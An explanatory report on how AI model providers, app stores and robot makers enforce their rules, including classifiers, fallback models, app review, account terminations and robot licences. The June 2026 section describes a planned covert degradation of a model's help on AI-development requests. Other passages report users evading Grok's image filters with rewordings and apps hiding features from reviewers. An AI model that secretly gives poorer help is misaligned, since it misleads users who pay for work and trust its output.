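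An identifier protects the firm only if users can't easily get a new one. A banned user who registers again with another email address will look like a new person, so OpenAI asks developers to prevent this. OpenAI may still cut off the firm after repeated violations.

The consequences for a user also depend on the subject area. Cyber suspensions are temporary. OpenAI's general procedure allows it to block a user's identifier completely when it is highly confident of a violation, and it currently applies such restrictions to suspicious biological or chemical activity. OpenAI can't currently unblock an individual identifier, so if the classifier is wrong about a chemistry student, the developer may have no proper way to restore that student's access.

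### Anthropic's classifiers and fallback models

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), which covers its consumer service, describes the company's classifiers as Claude models instructed or specially trained to detect particular violations. Several can run at once while the main model answers the user. Anthropic also compares uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material, and can act against whole accounts.

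When classifiers flag a request to one of Anthropic's strongest public models, a weaker model sometimes answers instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that requests about building exploits or malware go to Opus 4.8, an older model, and many sensitive biology requests go to Opus 5. In the company's apps, the user sees a notice that the model has changed and a label showing which one answered. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Opus 5.5 works similarly, but its safeguards block attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning outright, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

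The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user of the Belgian chatbot might trigger the safeguard by asking an innocent question about a suspicious file.

Developers who use the API have to set up fallback themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns status code 200, which normally means success. Anthropic puts the refusal and the category of classifier in separate fields. A program that checks only the status code could treat the refusal as a finished answer and show its user an empty screen.

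Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early Anthropic data indicating that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. The share is likely to be much lower for security firms, because Anthropic warns of high fallback rates even for routine cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic also advises against using Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research.

### The June 2026 dispute over hidden limits

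Anthropic originally planned to keep one of Fable 5's safeguards secret from the people it affected. It released the model on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card describing the model's safety tests and protections. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a passage from the card in which Anthropic announced limits on requests to help develop the most advanced language models, such as designing the specialised chips or the systems that train them. It said the reason was that recent models could speed up their own development. Anthropic's terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but a technical limit would also restrict people willing to ignore those terms.

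*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the measure as a silent switch to a less capable model. The system card described something harder to notice. In the passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Fable 5 would keep answering, but Anthropic would make it less effective by methods such as altering the prompt or steering the model's internal activity.

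AI researchers objected strongly. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that a company worried about AI speeding up AI development should stop using its best model for that work and let everyone else have it. On 10 June, Anthropic said it would keep the restriction but stop hiding it. Flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and API customers would receive a reason for each refusal. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez. The company also defended the limits on national security grounds and said they didn't affect the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but thought it would be better to drop this category of refusals entirely.

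Secrecy helps enforcement, because a person who sees a refusal can keep rewording the request until it works. But it harms legitimate users more than an open refusal does. A researcher could spend weeks on a training method that failed only because Claude had deliberately given poor help, while paying full price for that help. Users also couldn't report false positives they couldn't see, so Anthropic would have had fewer complaints to help it correct its classifier.

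### Speed, precision and cost

The sanctions differ in how quickly they stop a violation, how many other people they affect, and how much they cost a business that did nothing wrong.

| Sanction | Speed | Precision | Cost to an innocent business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Immediate, sometimes partway through an answer | One request | A failed answer, sometimes with a charge |
| Weaker model | Almost immediate | One request, or the rest of a conversation in Anthropic's apps | A poorer answer, at the weaker model's price |
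| Block on one end user | After repeated or serious signals | One person, if the developer sends identifiers | One lost customer |
| Loss of a model or feature | Often after a warning; faster in some cyber cases | Everyone in the organisation who uses it | A broken product until the firm regains access or changes model |
| Closed account | Usually the last step, but possible at once | Everyone, including users who broke no rule | All service from that provider, and possibly customised models |

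Refusing a request affects the fewest people, but the refusal may be based on a classifier's assessment of a single exchange. By the time a provider considers closing an account, it may have weeks of activity and a human reviewer's opinion, so it can be more confident that something is wrong. However, closing the account will affect far more people who had no part in it.

Fallback to a weaker model is usually the mildest option for a business if that model can do the job, but it can still cost money. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before giving any output, because it wants to make coordinated attacks on its safeguards more expensive. The billed categories are biology, frontier model development and attempts to extract reasoning. Cybersecurity requests blocked before output are free. Anthropic justifies the difference by its lower false-positive rates in the categories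 it bills, but customers can still be charged for legitimate requests blocked by mistake.

Anthropic and OpenAI have responded differently to similar work. In *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus*, Cornelißen (2026) describes the experiences of people reverse engineering the software in their own devices, who reported that Anthropic switched them to an older model while OpenAI restricted or closed some of their accounts.

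### What zero data retention hides

Some businesses with confidential data arrange for zero data retention, under which the provider processes their requests but doesn't store the content. A classifier can still screen each request as it arrives, but a human reviewer can't reread the conversation later to check whether an alarm was false, and an investigator can't connect innocuous questions asked days apart that together amount to a plan.

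OpenAI compensates by adding checks on these customers' individual requests. If a request looks suspicious, the customer may get a `cyber_policy` error, even in the middle of an answer. The same code can therefore mean that OpenAI has blocked one request or that it has suspended access, and the developer has to work out which. OpenAI also applies its activity thresholds to these customers, so it presumably keeps some record of the flags even without the text that triggered them.

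OpenAI separately monitors some AI agents for unintended actions, such as destroying data, and can send the developer an alert. For zero-retention requests, OpenAI leaves the alert's explanation blank, so the developer gets less information.

Anthropic generally requires members of its cyber programme to let it retain data so it can watch for misuse of the extra capabilities. An organisation that already has a retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can keep the exemption for internal use. Anthropic is also preparing a system that would let eligible organisations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. Ansari notes that monitoring each query intrudes on privacy more directly than monitoring a training run, and that the law on it is less developed than the technology.

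### Who fails the entry checks

Small security firms can do legitimate work and still lack the evidence that providers ask for. Anthropic considers a testing firm for Red Team Access if it has one recognised credential in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm without one must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and provide a recent report, contract or client reference. A skilled tester who left a large company six months ago to work alone would fail the age and staffing requirements. Anthropic offers such people Defense Access, but that doesn't cover the penetration tests they sell.

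Independent researchers face similar limits. Neither company accepts applications from individuals for its more permissive levels of cyber access, and Anthropic's life sciences programme is open only to organisations.

A public record of security work helps applicants get access. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that Anthropic approved one researcher about three hours after its safeguards had blocked them. It suggests that Anthropic looks for published research, named vulnerabilities, conference talks or a security firm with customers. This account relies on one case and an impression of the first people admitted, but it fits the evidence Anthropic requests. People who are early in their careers or whose clients insist on secrecy will have less of this evidence to offer.

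Providers can also withdraw access after granting it. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI removed some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue after correcting a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised but told them to reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee of approval.

Unsuccessful applicants can usually keep using the general models. Anthropic lets them reapply after seven days, and gives organisations that qualify for a lower level of access that level while it considers the rest of their application. OpenAI can't approve people in regions where Daybreak is unavailable, however strong their evidence is. Applicants from countries where a provider supports no service can't use its general models either, but they can still download an open-weight model. Cornelißen reports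 that some security consultants in supported countries have also begun to do this after running into the classifiers.

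## How AI products are reviewed before and after listing

Developers with access to a model usually need a store or directory to reach customers. Apple and Google run the main stores for phone apps. OpenAI and Anthropic run directories of add-ons that let ChatGPT and Claude use outside services, such as a calendar or an online shop. A store's reviewers can try a whole product before the public gets it, while a model provider's classifiers can check only the requests the product sends.

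### From submission to removal

Suppose a developer has made an iPhone app that turns photos into cartoons. The app sends each photo to the developer's server, which passes it to an image model. Under Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, the developer must submit a final version, keep the server running during review, and give the reviewer a working login or a demonstration mode.

The developer must also answer questions that determine the app's age rating, describe every new feature in specific terms and explain anything that isn't obvious. *Apple updates App Store rules on data use, age-gating, external software* (Sifaoui, 2025) reports that, since November 2025, developers who share personal data with third parties must also disclose where it will be used. The cartoon app's developer would have to do this if another company ran the image model.

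Apple scans the app for malware, and a human reviewer tries it. If the reviewer finds a problem, the developer can fix the app and resubmit it. If not, Apple lists it. Apple also reviews each later change to the program on the phone.

After an app is listed, Apple can act on complaints, press reports or its own checks. MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) describes changes under which Apple could remove an app that has no plan for dealing with content violations. For serious or repeated breaches, Apple can expel a developer from its developer programme, which removes all of that developer's apps.

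### Four stores and directories

Many add-ons for ChatGPT and Claude use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting an AI model to outside software. The developer usually runs that software on a server, so the directory's operator reviews software it doesn't host.

| Store or directory | What it lists | What the developer supplies | Where the product runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT directory | Plugins, which may contain MCP connections, reusable instructions called skills, or both | Connection details and testing guidance | Often on the developer's server |
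| Claude connector directory | MCP connections | Access to a working server | On the developer's server |
| Apple's App Store | Complete apps | The final app, a login or demonstration mode, and answers about age suitability | On the phone, often with a remote model |
| Google Play | Complete apps | The app and information for its age rating | On the phone, often with a remote model |

OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* apply to every plugin in the ChatGPT directory, with extra requirements for those that connect to a server. Developers submit a plugin, wait for approval and then publish it. When OpenAI first opened submissions, developers could track the status of their review online, according to its *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*.

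Anthropic's *Connector review criteria* focus on a connector's tools, which are the individual actions Claude can take through it. Reviewers check how the developer has divided, named and described these tools. The descriptions affect safety because Claude relies on them to choose a tool. If a shop described a tool as looking up orders when it could also cancel them, Claude might cancel an order while trying to answer a question about it.

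Anthropic's *Software Directory Policy* (2026) provides for reviews before and after listing, and Anthropic may require developers to fix problems to stay listed. Anthropic's earlier directory terms required developers to authorise security testing of their servers. Listing is free, and Anthropic's *Partnership FAQ* rules out a faster track for favoured companies.

Apple and Google also judge content. Apple forbids material that is "just plain creepy" and tells developers they will know when they have crossed the line. It is more specific about drug dosage calculators, which must come from an approved organisation, such as a hospital or the drug's manufacturer, or have approval from a medical regulator. Apple can enforce that rule by checking who made or approved the app, without testing every dose it might recommend.

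Apple applies fewer rules to apps that people install from other marketplaces, which it permits in the European Union and Japan. Under the April 2026 version of its guidelines, Apple checked these apps for hidden features and risks of physical harm but did not apply its ban on pornography.

### Behaviour that changes after approval

Review works best on products that behave the same way every time. A reviewer who opens every screen of a calculator app has seen most of what it can do. The cartoon app's results depend on the photos and instructions users supply, and a reviewer can try only a few. If one request in 200 produced a forbidden image, a reviewer who made 20 random requests would have about a 10% chance of seeing one. If the public made 100,000 requests a day, the app would produce about 500 forbidden images daily.

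The developer can also change the app's behaviour without changing the program Apple approved. Apple forbids apps from downloading code that alters their features, but the image model runs on a server. If the developer switches to a cheaper model with weaker safeguards, nothing triggers a new review. Apple's guidelines require developers to declare product changes, but Apple relies on them to report these changes themselves.

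Sometimes an app's developer doesn't know what the AI model it uses can do. In *Dangerous by Design*, an April 2026 investigation by the research group Tech Transparency Project, testers asked an app called Uncensored AI to show a woman in a photo topless. The app, which used xAI's Grok to make images, complied. The app's developer replied that "we had no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content" and tightened the settings.

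Developers can use a remote server to deceive reviewers. Tsai (2026), in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, quotes a WIRED investigation into a network of more than 400 apps and web domains. Many of the apps supposedly offered ordinary services, such as language lessons or workout coaching. Bouchaud, who reverse engineered the code, found that each newly downloaded app sent the server details such as the user's location and language. The server then determined whether the app showed its ordinary version or one that made explicit images from users' photos.

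One apparent trigger was reaching the app through a particular advertisement on Meta's platforms. A reviewer who opened the app directly would probably see only language lessons. The network had been publishing apps for about a year, sometimes dozens a week. To catch such an app, a store would have to click the advertisement, install the app as a customer would, and repeat the test after approval.

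### Tests with voice apps and custom GPTs

Researchers were measuring the failures of this kind of review before ChatGPT existed. In *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (2020), Cheng and colleagues submitted small voice apps that deliberately broke the platforms' content or privacy rules. Amazon approved all 234 apps written for Alexa, and Google approved 148 (39%) of the 381 written for Google Assistant. Because the researchers had planted the violations, they knew that each approval was a mistake. Their figures don't measure how many ordinary apps broke the rules, since few developers set out to do so.

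*Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez et al., 2025) tested 782 custom GPTs that were already public. Its automated system sent them requests that invited a breach of OpenAI's policies, and a language model judged the answers. About 59% of the GPTs showed signs of non-compliance. The sample came from romantic, cybersecurity and academic GPTs, so the proportion may not hold for the whole store. Much of the bad behaviour came from OpenAI's underlying model, so a reviewer who read only the creator's instructions would have missed it.

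### Undressing apps in the phone stores

"Nudify" apps use AI to make a clothed person in a photo appear naked. Google Play bans apps that claim to undress people, even as a prank, and Apple's ban on pornography covers them too. *Broken Promises*, published by the Tech Transparency Project in January 2026, searched both stores for terms such as "nudify" and "undress". It tested dozens of the results, and dozens more apps from a list that CNBC supplied. The testers uploaded AI-generated pictures of fictional women, then asked each app to undress the woman or put her face on a naked body.

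The group counted 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could digitally undress women. Since 38 were in both, there were 64 different apps in all. The analytics firm AppMagic put their combined downloads at 705 million, but that includes everyone who installed a general photo or video editor for some other purpose. The group also counted apps that put women in bikinis, and it judged some apps only by the templates they advertised because testing them would have required payment.

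Several developers had forbidden this use in their own terms. DreamFace, which Apple's store rated as suitable for ages nine and up, produced a topless video on request even though its terms banned sexually explicit content. Another app detected adult content and blurred the picture, but the tester could tap to reveal it. Its Polish developer accepted the finding and released an updated Android version, but needed longer to fix the iPhone version.

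Apple and Google declined to comment to the group. Apple told CNBC that it had removed 28 of the apps and warned the developers of others, though the group counted 27 removals. Google removed 31.

In its April investigation, Tech Transparency Project searched both app stores for seven terms, including "deepnude" and "face swap", and tried the first ten results for each. Of the 46 different apps that Apple's store returned, 18 could undress women or show them scantily clad, as could 20 of Google's 49. Someone looking for a forbidden app could therefore find one in minutes. Both stores also showed advertisements for such apps. The proportions, about 40% in each store, don't apply to photo apps in general, because most of the searches were for sexual or deceptive content.

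Apple removed 15 apps after this investigation and again declined to comment. Google removed seven. Its spokesperson, Dan Jackson, said the company investigates reported violations and was continuing enforcement. He also said the International Age Rating Coalition, rather than Google, sets the age ratings on Google Play.

Some apps had improved since January. DreamFace and RemakeFace no longer produced nude images in the group's tests, but they still put women in bikinis, which the group considered a breach of Google's rule against degrading or objectifying people. Some developers disagreed. A lawyer for Reface, which the group also criticised for its bikini templates, said Google had investigated the app and found it fully compliant. The headline counts therefore include both clear violations and cases where the store and its critics may disagree about whether an app breaks the rules.

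Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores* gives a better idea of how common the problem is among apps with an ordinary purpose. It reports that researchers at Cornell and Georgetown manually tested 155 face-swapping apps, which developers typically market as a way to make friends laugh. The researchers found that 109 (70%) could create nude images of people without their consent. Another 16 refused some attempts but not all.

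In July 2026, San Francisco's city attorney demanded that Apple remove eight AI "nudify" apps from its store and that Google remove five, according to MacRumors' *Apple and Google Hit With Demand to Pull AI 'Nudify' Apps* (2026). Google said it had deleted all five, along with hundreds of other apps. Apple removed three and began closing their developers' accounts. It told the developers of four others to fix violations or risk removal.

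Apple revised its guidelines on 16 October (Mendes, 2026, *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification*). Rule 1.2, on moderating users' content, now expressly covers intimate images made without consent, including those made with AI. *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* (Rijo, 2026) reports that developers who don't fix violations after Apple notifies them risk removal. A new rule, 2.5.19, targets apps that conceal their purpose during review. *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* (Rechsteiner, 2026) adds that developers who break this rule can be expelled from Apple's programme.

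These rules may make enforcement easier to explain, but they don't help a reviewer see what is hidden on a server. Tsai points out that Apple had already banned pornography and hidden features. He thinks App Review can police this kind of deception only after it happens.

### Grok and the January 2026 scandal

Apple handled its best-known image-abuse case in private. After people used Grok to make sexualised pictures of women and children, three Democratic senators urged Apple and Google to remove Grok and the social network X from their app stores until Elon Musk dealt with the problem (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*).

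Apple replied on 30 January in a letter that NBC News later obtained. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reports that Apple found both X and Grok in breach of its guidelines and demanded a plan for better moderation. Apple rejected the first update because the changes "didn't go far enough". It then decided that X had largely fixed its violations, but it rejected another version of Grok and threatened to remove the app. Apple approved Grok after further changes.

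The letter gives only Apple's account of its decisions. Outside tests suggest that the changes stopped the most direct requests. Grok's own apps blocked attempts to undress women in uploaded photos when Tech Transparency Project tested them for its April report. But 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* reports that NBC News found dozens of sexualised images of real people posted on X over a month, though far fewer than in January. Users got around the restrictions by asking for towels, sports bras or tight costumes. xAI told NBC that it strictly prohibits explicit deepfakes made without consent and the use of its tools to undress real people.

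iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff* accuses Apple of selective enforcement, because it had removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, over a harm that seemed smaller. Grok was not the only app to get another chance, however. Apple also gave some developers of lesser-known nudify apps time to fix violations. Grok stayed available while Apple and xAI negotiated, so people could go on using the version that Apple had judged to be in breach. Google has given no comparable public account of its dealings with xAI.

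### Apps that make other apps

Apple was stricter with some "vibe coding" apps, which write software from a user's plain-language description. Its rule 2.5.2 bans apps from downloading or running code that changes their features, with a limited exception for educational apps that let users see and edit all the code. The rule is hard to apply to vibe coding apps because reviewers must decide whether to approve an app before they can see the programs its users will ask for.

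Anything, one of these apps, launched on the iPhone in November 2025. MacRumors' *Apple Pulls Vibe Coding App 'Anything' From App Store, Escalating Enforcement* (2026) reports that Apple blocked its updates from December and removed it on 26 March 2026. Apple also blocked updates to two similar apps, Replit and Vibecode. Anything was back in the store by 3 April. Index.vn's *Apple blocks AI programming apps*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says Apple removed Anything twice.

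The removals and the app's return are well documented, but Apple's reasons are less clear. Dhruv Amin, a co-founder of Anything, said Apple had cited rule 2.5.2. Apple had rejected an update he submitted that would show users' new apps in a web browser instead of running them inside Anything. 9to5Mac interprets Apple's position as allowing tools that help people build apps, but not apps that change their own behaviour by running unreviewed code. On that reading, Amin's update should have largely solved the problem.

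Tsai's *Updates to Vibe Coding Apps Rejected From the App Store* collects criticism of Apple's decisions, including that Apple could lose revenue when vibe coding apps create software that never passes through its store. That gives Apple a commercial motive, but it doesn't prove the motive explains the removal. Apple also had more apps to review. Index.vn reports that submissions rose 84% in one quarter, partly because of AI coding tools.

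### Developers who lost their accounts

Apple terminated 193,000 developer accounts in 2025, according to Rijo. The total doesn't separate fraudsters from developers who had made a mistake or done nothing wrong. Many of the public complaints concern section 3.2(f) of Apple's developer agreement, which Apple uses against dishonest conduct.

In January 2026, Apple accused the maker of PhotoMagic, an AI photo editor, of repeatedly breaking its guidelines "in an attempt to evade the review process". The developer asked for advice in the Apple forum thread *Pending Termination under Section 3.2(f)* while an appeal was pending. In another thread, *Apple destroyed four years of work and never told us why*, a team of six said Apple had accused it of dishonesty in May without naming an app, version or action. The team said it had asked for details six times in three months and received the same standard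 reply twice.

A developer in *3.2(f) triggered* did get a reason, but found it too vague to act on. The feedback, "overtly sexual", might have referred to the pictures, voice-over, text or relationships between characters. Each failed guess led to another submission, and repeated submissions can look like attempts to evade review.

These reports come from the developers themselves, and outsiders can't see Apple's evidence. Old complaints can also circulate as if they were new. *Developer Accounts Removed* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces one developer's story of losing an account and all its apps, but the termination dates from August 2023. A reader commented that the same developer now praises Apple publicly and claims to have a personal manager at the App Store.

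Phillip Shoemaker, who once ran App Review, partly supports the complaints. In posts quoted by Tsai, he says he deliberately kept the guidelines vague so that reviewers could judge new kinds of apps, but expected reviewers to tell developers what they had found wrong. He examined a termination letter sent to the developer of an AI photo app and found that it cited no app, version, date or screenshot.

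Shoemaker also says that a separate fraud team used to issue 3.2(f) terminations, and only for offences such as payment fraud and fake reviews. Since about mid-2026, he has seen App Review issue them itself. If he is right, the reviewers who handle a developer's repeated resubmissions also decide whether that developer is dishonest. He knows the old system first-hand, but he infers the new one from letters and developers' reports.

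Apple has a reason to withhold some details, since a network that publishes dozens of deceptive apps a week could use those details to avoid detection. That reason is weaker when an identifiable developer has offered to remove any feature Apple objects to. Apple could name the app and the rule without revealing how it detected the violation.

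## Licences and safety rules for robots and connected devices

Robot makers attach their safety rules to the sale or lease of the hardware, to the SDK, and to any online account the robot needs. When Apple removes an app from its store, the phone still works, but a robot maker that withdraws permission has to deal with a machine in a customer's building that can fall on someone.

### What buyers and lessees agree to

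The American company Boston Dynamics makes Spot, a four-legged robot for industrial work. Boston Dynamics' main low-cost rival is Unitree, based in Hangzhou, China. Kharon, a firm that investigates companies' links to sanctions and security risks, puts Spot's price at $75,000 and that of Unitree's robot dogs at less than $3,000.

Under Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020), last revised in December 2025, customers may not use Spot as a weapon, to enable a weapon, or to intentionally harm or intimidate a person or animal. If they do, the software licence ends automatically and the company may disable some or all of the robot's functions. It may also disable functions if a university that bought Spot at an academic discount uses it for non-academic work.

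The disabling clause does not require a warning or provide for an appeal. Boston Dynamics described a slower process in 2020, when Michael Perry, then a vice president, told the Associated Press (in a report carried by NDTV) that the company could void a violator's warranty, refuse repairs and decline to renew the licence, which would eventually deactivate the robot. He also said the company had turned away a customer who wanted Spot for a haunted house.

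Boston Dynamics keeps more control over robots it leases out. Its *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023), also revised in December 2025, allow it to inspect a robot on ten days' notice. Credible information that a customer intends to break a material term is enough to put the customer in default, and the company may then repossess the robot "wherever found, with or without legal process".

Unitree has a narrower weapons rule. Its disclaimer for robot dogs forbids uses connected with terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, and "any other military purposes that jeopardize national security and interests". The disclaimer doesn't specify which nation's security counts. Read literally, the rule might allow an army to put a rifle on the robot, since the army would argue that it was protecting national security. Unitree also reserves the final right to interpret the disclaimer and can change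 it without notice.

| | Spot, bought | Spot, leased | Unitree robot dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Banned, as is intimidation | Banned, as is intimidation | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses banned |
| Operators | Training course for US police and public safety users | Trained people only | Adults only, and not in crowds |
| Modification | Needs permission; otherwise voids the warranty | Needs permission | Needs permission; otherwise voids the warranty |
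| Remote disabling | Allowed after listed breaches | No express clause, but the company can repossess | Users under sanctions may be unable to use some functions |
| Resale | Hardware can be resold, but the software licence can't be transferred | No sale or sublease without consent | No rule in the disclaimer |

The resale terms for Spot give Boston Dynamics some control over second-hand robots. A buyer gets the hardware but no licence for the software that makes the robot walk, and so needs the company's cooperation. Unitree's disclaimer doesn't give it similar control.

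Distributors and other makers set their own rules. *Varnostna Navodila Unitree Humanoids*, a safety sheet from the distributor Legit for Unitree's humanoid robots, bans all military applications and any use of weapons, which is stricter than Unitree's own rule for its robot dogs. The Chinese maker EngineAI prohibits "dangerous modification" in the agreement for its robot control terminal. UBTech, another Chinese company, requires buyers to use its Walker Tienkung humanoid for research at first. They can use it commercially only after further development that meets the legal requirements for the intended setting.

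### Safety functions in the SDK

Boston Dynamics enforces some limits through software. A developer who wants to control Spot's joints directly needs a special licence installed on the robot, according to the company's *Spot Release Notes*. Customers without the licence can't use joint control, so the company doesn't have to detect a breach. It warns buyers of its joint-level research licence that programs using joint control may make Spot behave unexpectedly.

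Spot also has a software emergency stop. A developer's program regularly sends the robot a message confirming that the two can still communicate. If the messages stop for longer than a set time, the robot cuts power to its motors. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* explains that in version 3.2 and earlier, the motors would not start until a developer had set up the emergency stop. From version 3.3 onwards, developers can run the robot without it.

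Under the old requirement, developers chose the time limit themselves, up to 65,530 seconds, or just over 18 hours. A program could therefore comply and still leave a robot running for most of a day after losing contact. Making the function optional removed a nominal safeguard for careless developers, though developers can still use it with a limit of a few seconds.

### DJI's flight zones

The Chinese drone maker DJI relaxed a much better-known limit, the software that for years had kept its drones out of certain zones, such as those around major airports, unless the pilot obtained an unlock. In January 2025, DJI replaced these blocks in the United States with warnings that pilots could dismiss, based on the Federal Aviation Administration's maps. It had already made a similar change in much of Europe, and argued that operators were responsible for their flights.

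The change did not affect aviation law, so a pilot who ignored the warning could still face a penalty. But the old software stopped careless pilots before take-off, whereas a penalty comes after the flight and only if someone identifies the pilot. The blocks could also delay authorised flights. For example, a fire crew with permission to fly near an airport might have had to wait for DJI to unlock its drone.

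DJI made the change through software updates, so it also affected drones that people already owned. Manufacturers can use such updates to remove safety functions as well as add them, without asking the people their drones fly over.

Contracts can't easily replace such a block. DJI's *End-User License Agreement* for running its 4G service on a private server binds the employer as the licensee when an employee accepts the terms for work. This establishes who is answerable to DJI, but it doesn't physically keep a drone away from a runway.

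### The 2022 pledge against weapons

On 6 October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published an open letter promising not to weaponise their general-purpose robots. The companies said that a few people had recently publicised makeshift attempts to arm robots on general sale. *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (Axios, 2022) reproduces the letter.

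The companies promised not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots", or the software they develop for advanced robotics, and not to support others in doing so. They made weaker promises to review customers' intended uses "when possible" and to explore technical features that might reduce the risk of weaponisation. They set no deadline for these features and did not provide for outside audits or for penalties if a signatory broke its promises. They also said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

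That exception allows for military customers. Boston Dynamics' *An Ethical Approach to Mobile Robots in Our Communities* supports sales to police and armed forces for work such as inspecting unexploded bombs. It says the company discusses intended uses with prospective customers, but gives no figures for how many the company has refused. The company's sale terms require US police to publish a policy on their use of Spot before the first robot arrives, and the policy should address weaponisation.

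Open Robotics developed the Robot Operating System (ROS), free software that many robot makers build on. The current generation, ROS 2, is mostly under the Apache 2.0 licence, so Open Robotics could decline to help a weapons project but couldn't use the licence to stop the project from using its code.

The pledge also doesn't apply to companies that never signed it. AOL's *Meet the Chinese army's latest weapon* reports that Ghost Robotics, an American maker, showed a robot dog with a custom gun in 2021, and that by 2023 the US Army was exploring how to use such a system. A military customer refused by Boston Dynamics could buy a robot designed to carry a weapon from another company.

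### Armed Unitree robots since the pledge

Most of the public evidence about compliance concerns Unitree, which already knew in 2022 that it had trouble tracing its robots. That August, a machine that looked like its Go1 appeared with a rocket launcher at a Russian arms fair. South China Morning Post's *Chinese robotic dog maker Unitree distances itself from Russian report* reports that Unitree said its products were for civilians only, that it could not track where the machine had come from, and that resellers were to blame. Unitree signed the pledge less than two months later.

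Armed Unitree robots have since appeared repeatedly. Kharon reports that US Marines tested one with a rocket launcher in November 2023. In April 2025, a Chinese military video showed a robot dog firing an automatic rifle, with the logo of Unitree's Go2 visible. That July, a vocational college in Chongqing displayed two armed Unitree dogs in a military training exercise, and one launched a rocket across an athletics field.

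China's state broadcaster showed Unitree's B1 robots in an exercise with Cambodian forces in May 2024, but accounts of the robots' role differ. Kharon describes them as working alongside armed drones, while ThreatBeat's *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers* says the robots themselves carried assault rifles. Steinwehr (2026), in *Are China's robot soldiers just AI fakes?*, identified a widely shared video of humanoid robots at a shooting range as AI-generated.

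Unitree denies selling to China's military, and Kharon could not establish how the military got the company's robots. According to ThreatBeat, Unitree said in August 2025 that third parties had made all the military modifications. If that is true, Unitree may have kept its promise not to arm robots itself. Its promise not to support others in doing so is harder to assess, because it depends on what Unitree knew about its customers.

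University sales give the clearest reason for doubt. Kharon found that at least eight of Unitree's university customers hold licences for classified defence research and manufacturing. One of them, North University of China, stated in documents from December 2022, about two months after the pledge, that it had bought Unitree products for "weapon science and technology". The documents don't prove that Unitree knew this purpose, but a review of the customer's plans could have uncovered it.

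Unitree may also be unable to say how the Chinese military uses its robots. China introduced rules in March 2025 that restrict what people can publish about the military. Austin Wang, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told Kharon that Unitree could not legally disclose such details even if it knew them.

The sightings continued in 2026. A Reuters investigation, summarised in *OpenAI hits pause on training in Hugging Face aftermath* (Lazarus, 2026), found that Unitree's dogs appear in Chinese military drills, sometimes armed. *China’s newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that an armed version of the AS2-W, a Unitree robot with wheeled legs, appeared in joint drills weeks before the company unveiled the model. If the AS2-W was not yet on sale, an unauthorised reseller is a less likely explanation than it was for the Go1.

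Unitree's own products may also test the limits of the pledge. In October 2026, the company released a teaser for a bodyguard robot, which *Unitree Unveils Fearsome Bodyguard Robot* (Landymore, 2026) describes as performing heroic interventions. The pledge covers weapons and doesn't forbid a robot from restraining someone with its own body. Boston Dynamics' ban on harm and intimidation would restrict such a product more.

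### A voice-controlled rifle

Model providers have also acted against physical products, although they control only the software. In January 2025, OpenAI cut off an engineer known online as STS 3D, who had built a motorised rifle that responded to spoken commands. The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks developer who linked ChatGPT to weapons system* reports that he used OpenAI's Realtime API, a service for live spoken conversation. His widely shared video showed the rifle aiming and firing automatically.

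The case was easy to judge because the builder had published the evidence himself and OpenAI forbids weapons development. The Decoder says OpenAI acted quickly, but does not say exactly how long after the video the builder lost access.

When OpenAI closed the engineer's account, the rifle lost its voice interface, but he still had the gun, the motors and the software that moved them. Only he or the authorities could dismantle it. To restore voice control, he would have needed only another model that could turn a spoken request into a simple command, and people can download such models.

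### Kumma's audit and return

FoloToy's Kumma bear was on sale to families, so OpenAI's suspension of its maker affected children who already owned one. In a statement on the suspension, quoted in 80 Level's *AI Powered Teddy Bear Found Telling Children About Fetishes*, OpenAI said that its rules on minors apply to every developer using its API and that "we monitor and enforce them". But PIRG's testers found this breach, and OpenAI confirmed the suspension a day after their report.

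PIRG tested three toys for children aged three to 12 and found that FoloToy's Kumma had the weakest safeguards. According to Landymore, FoloToy first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but within a few days it suspended sales of all its products and announced a "company-wide, end-to-end safety audit".

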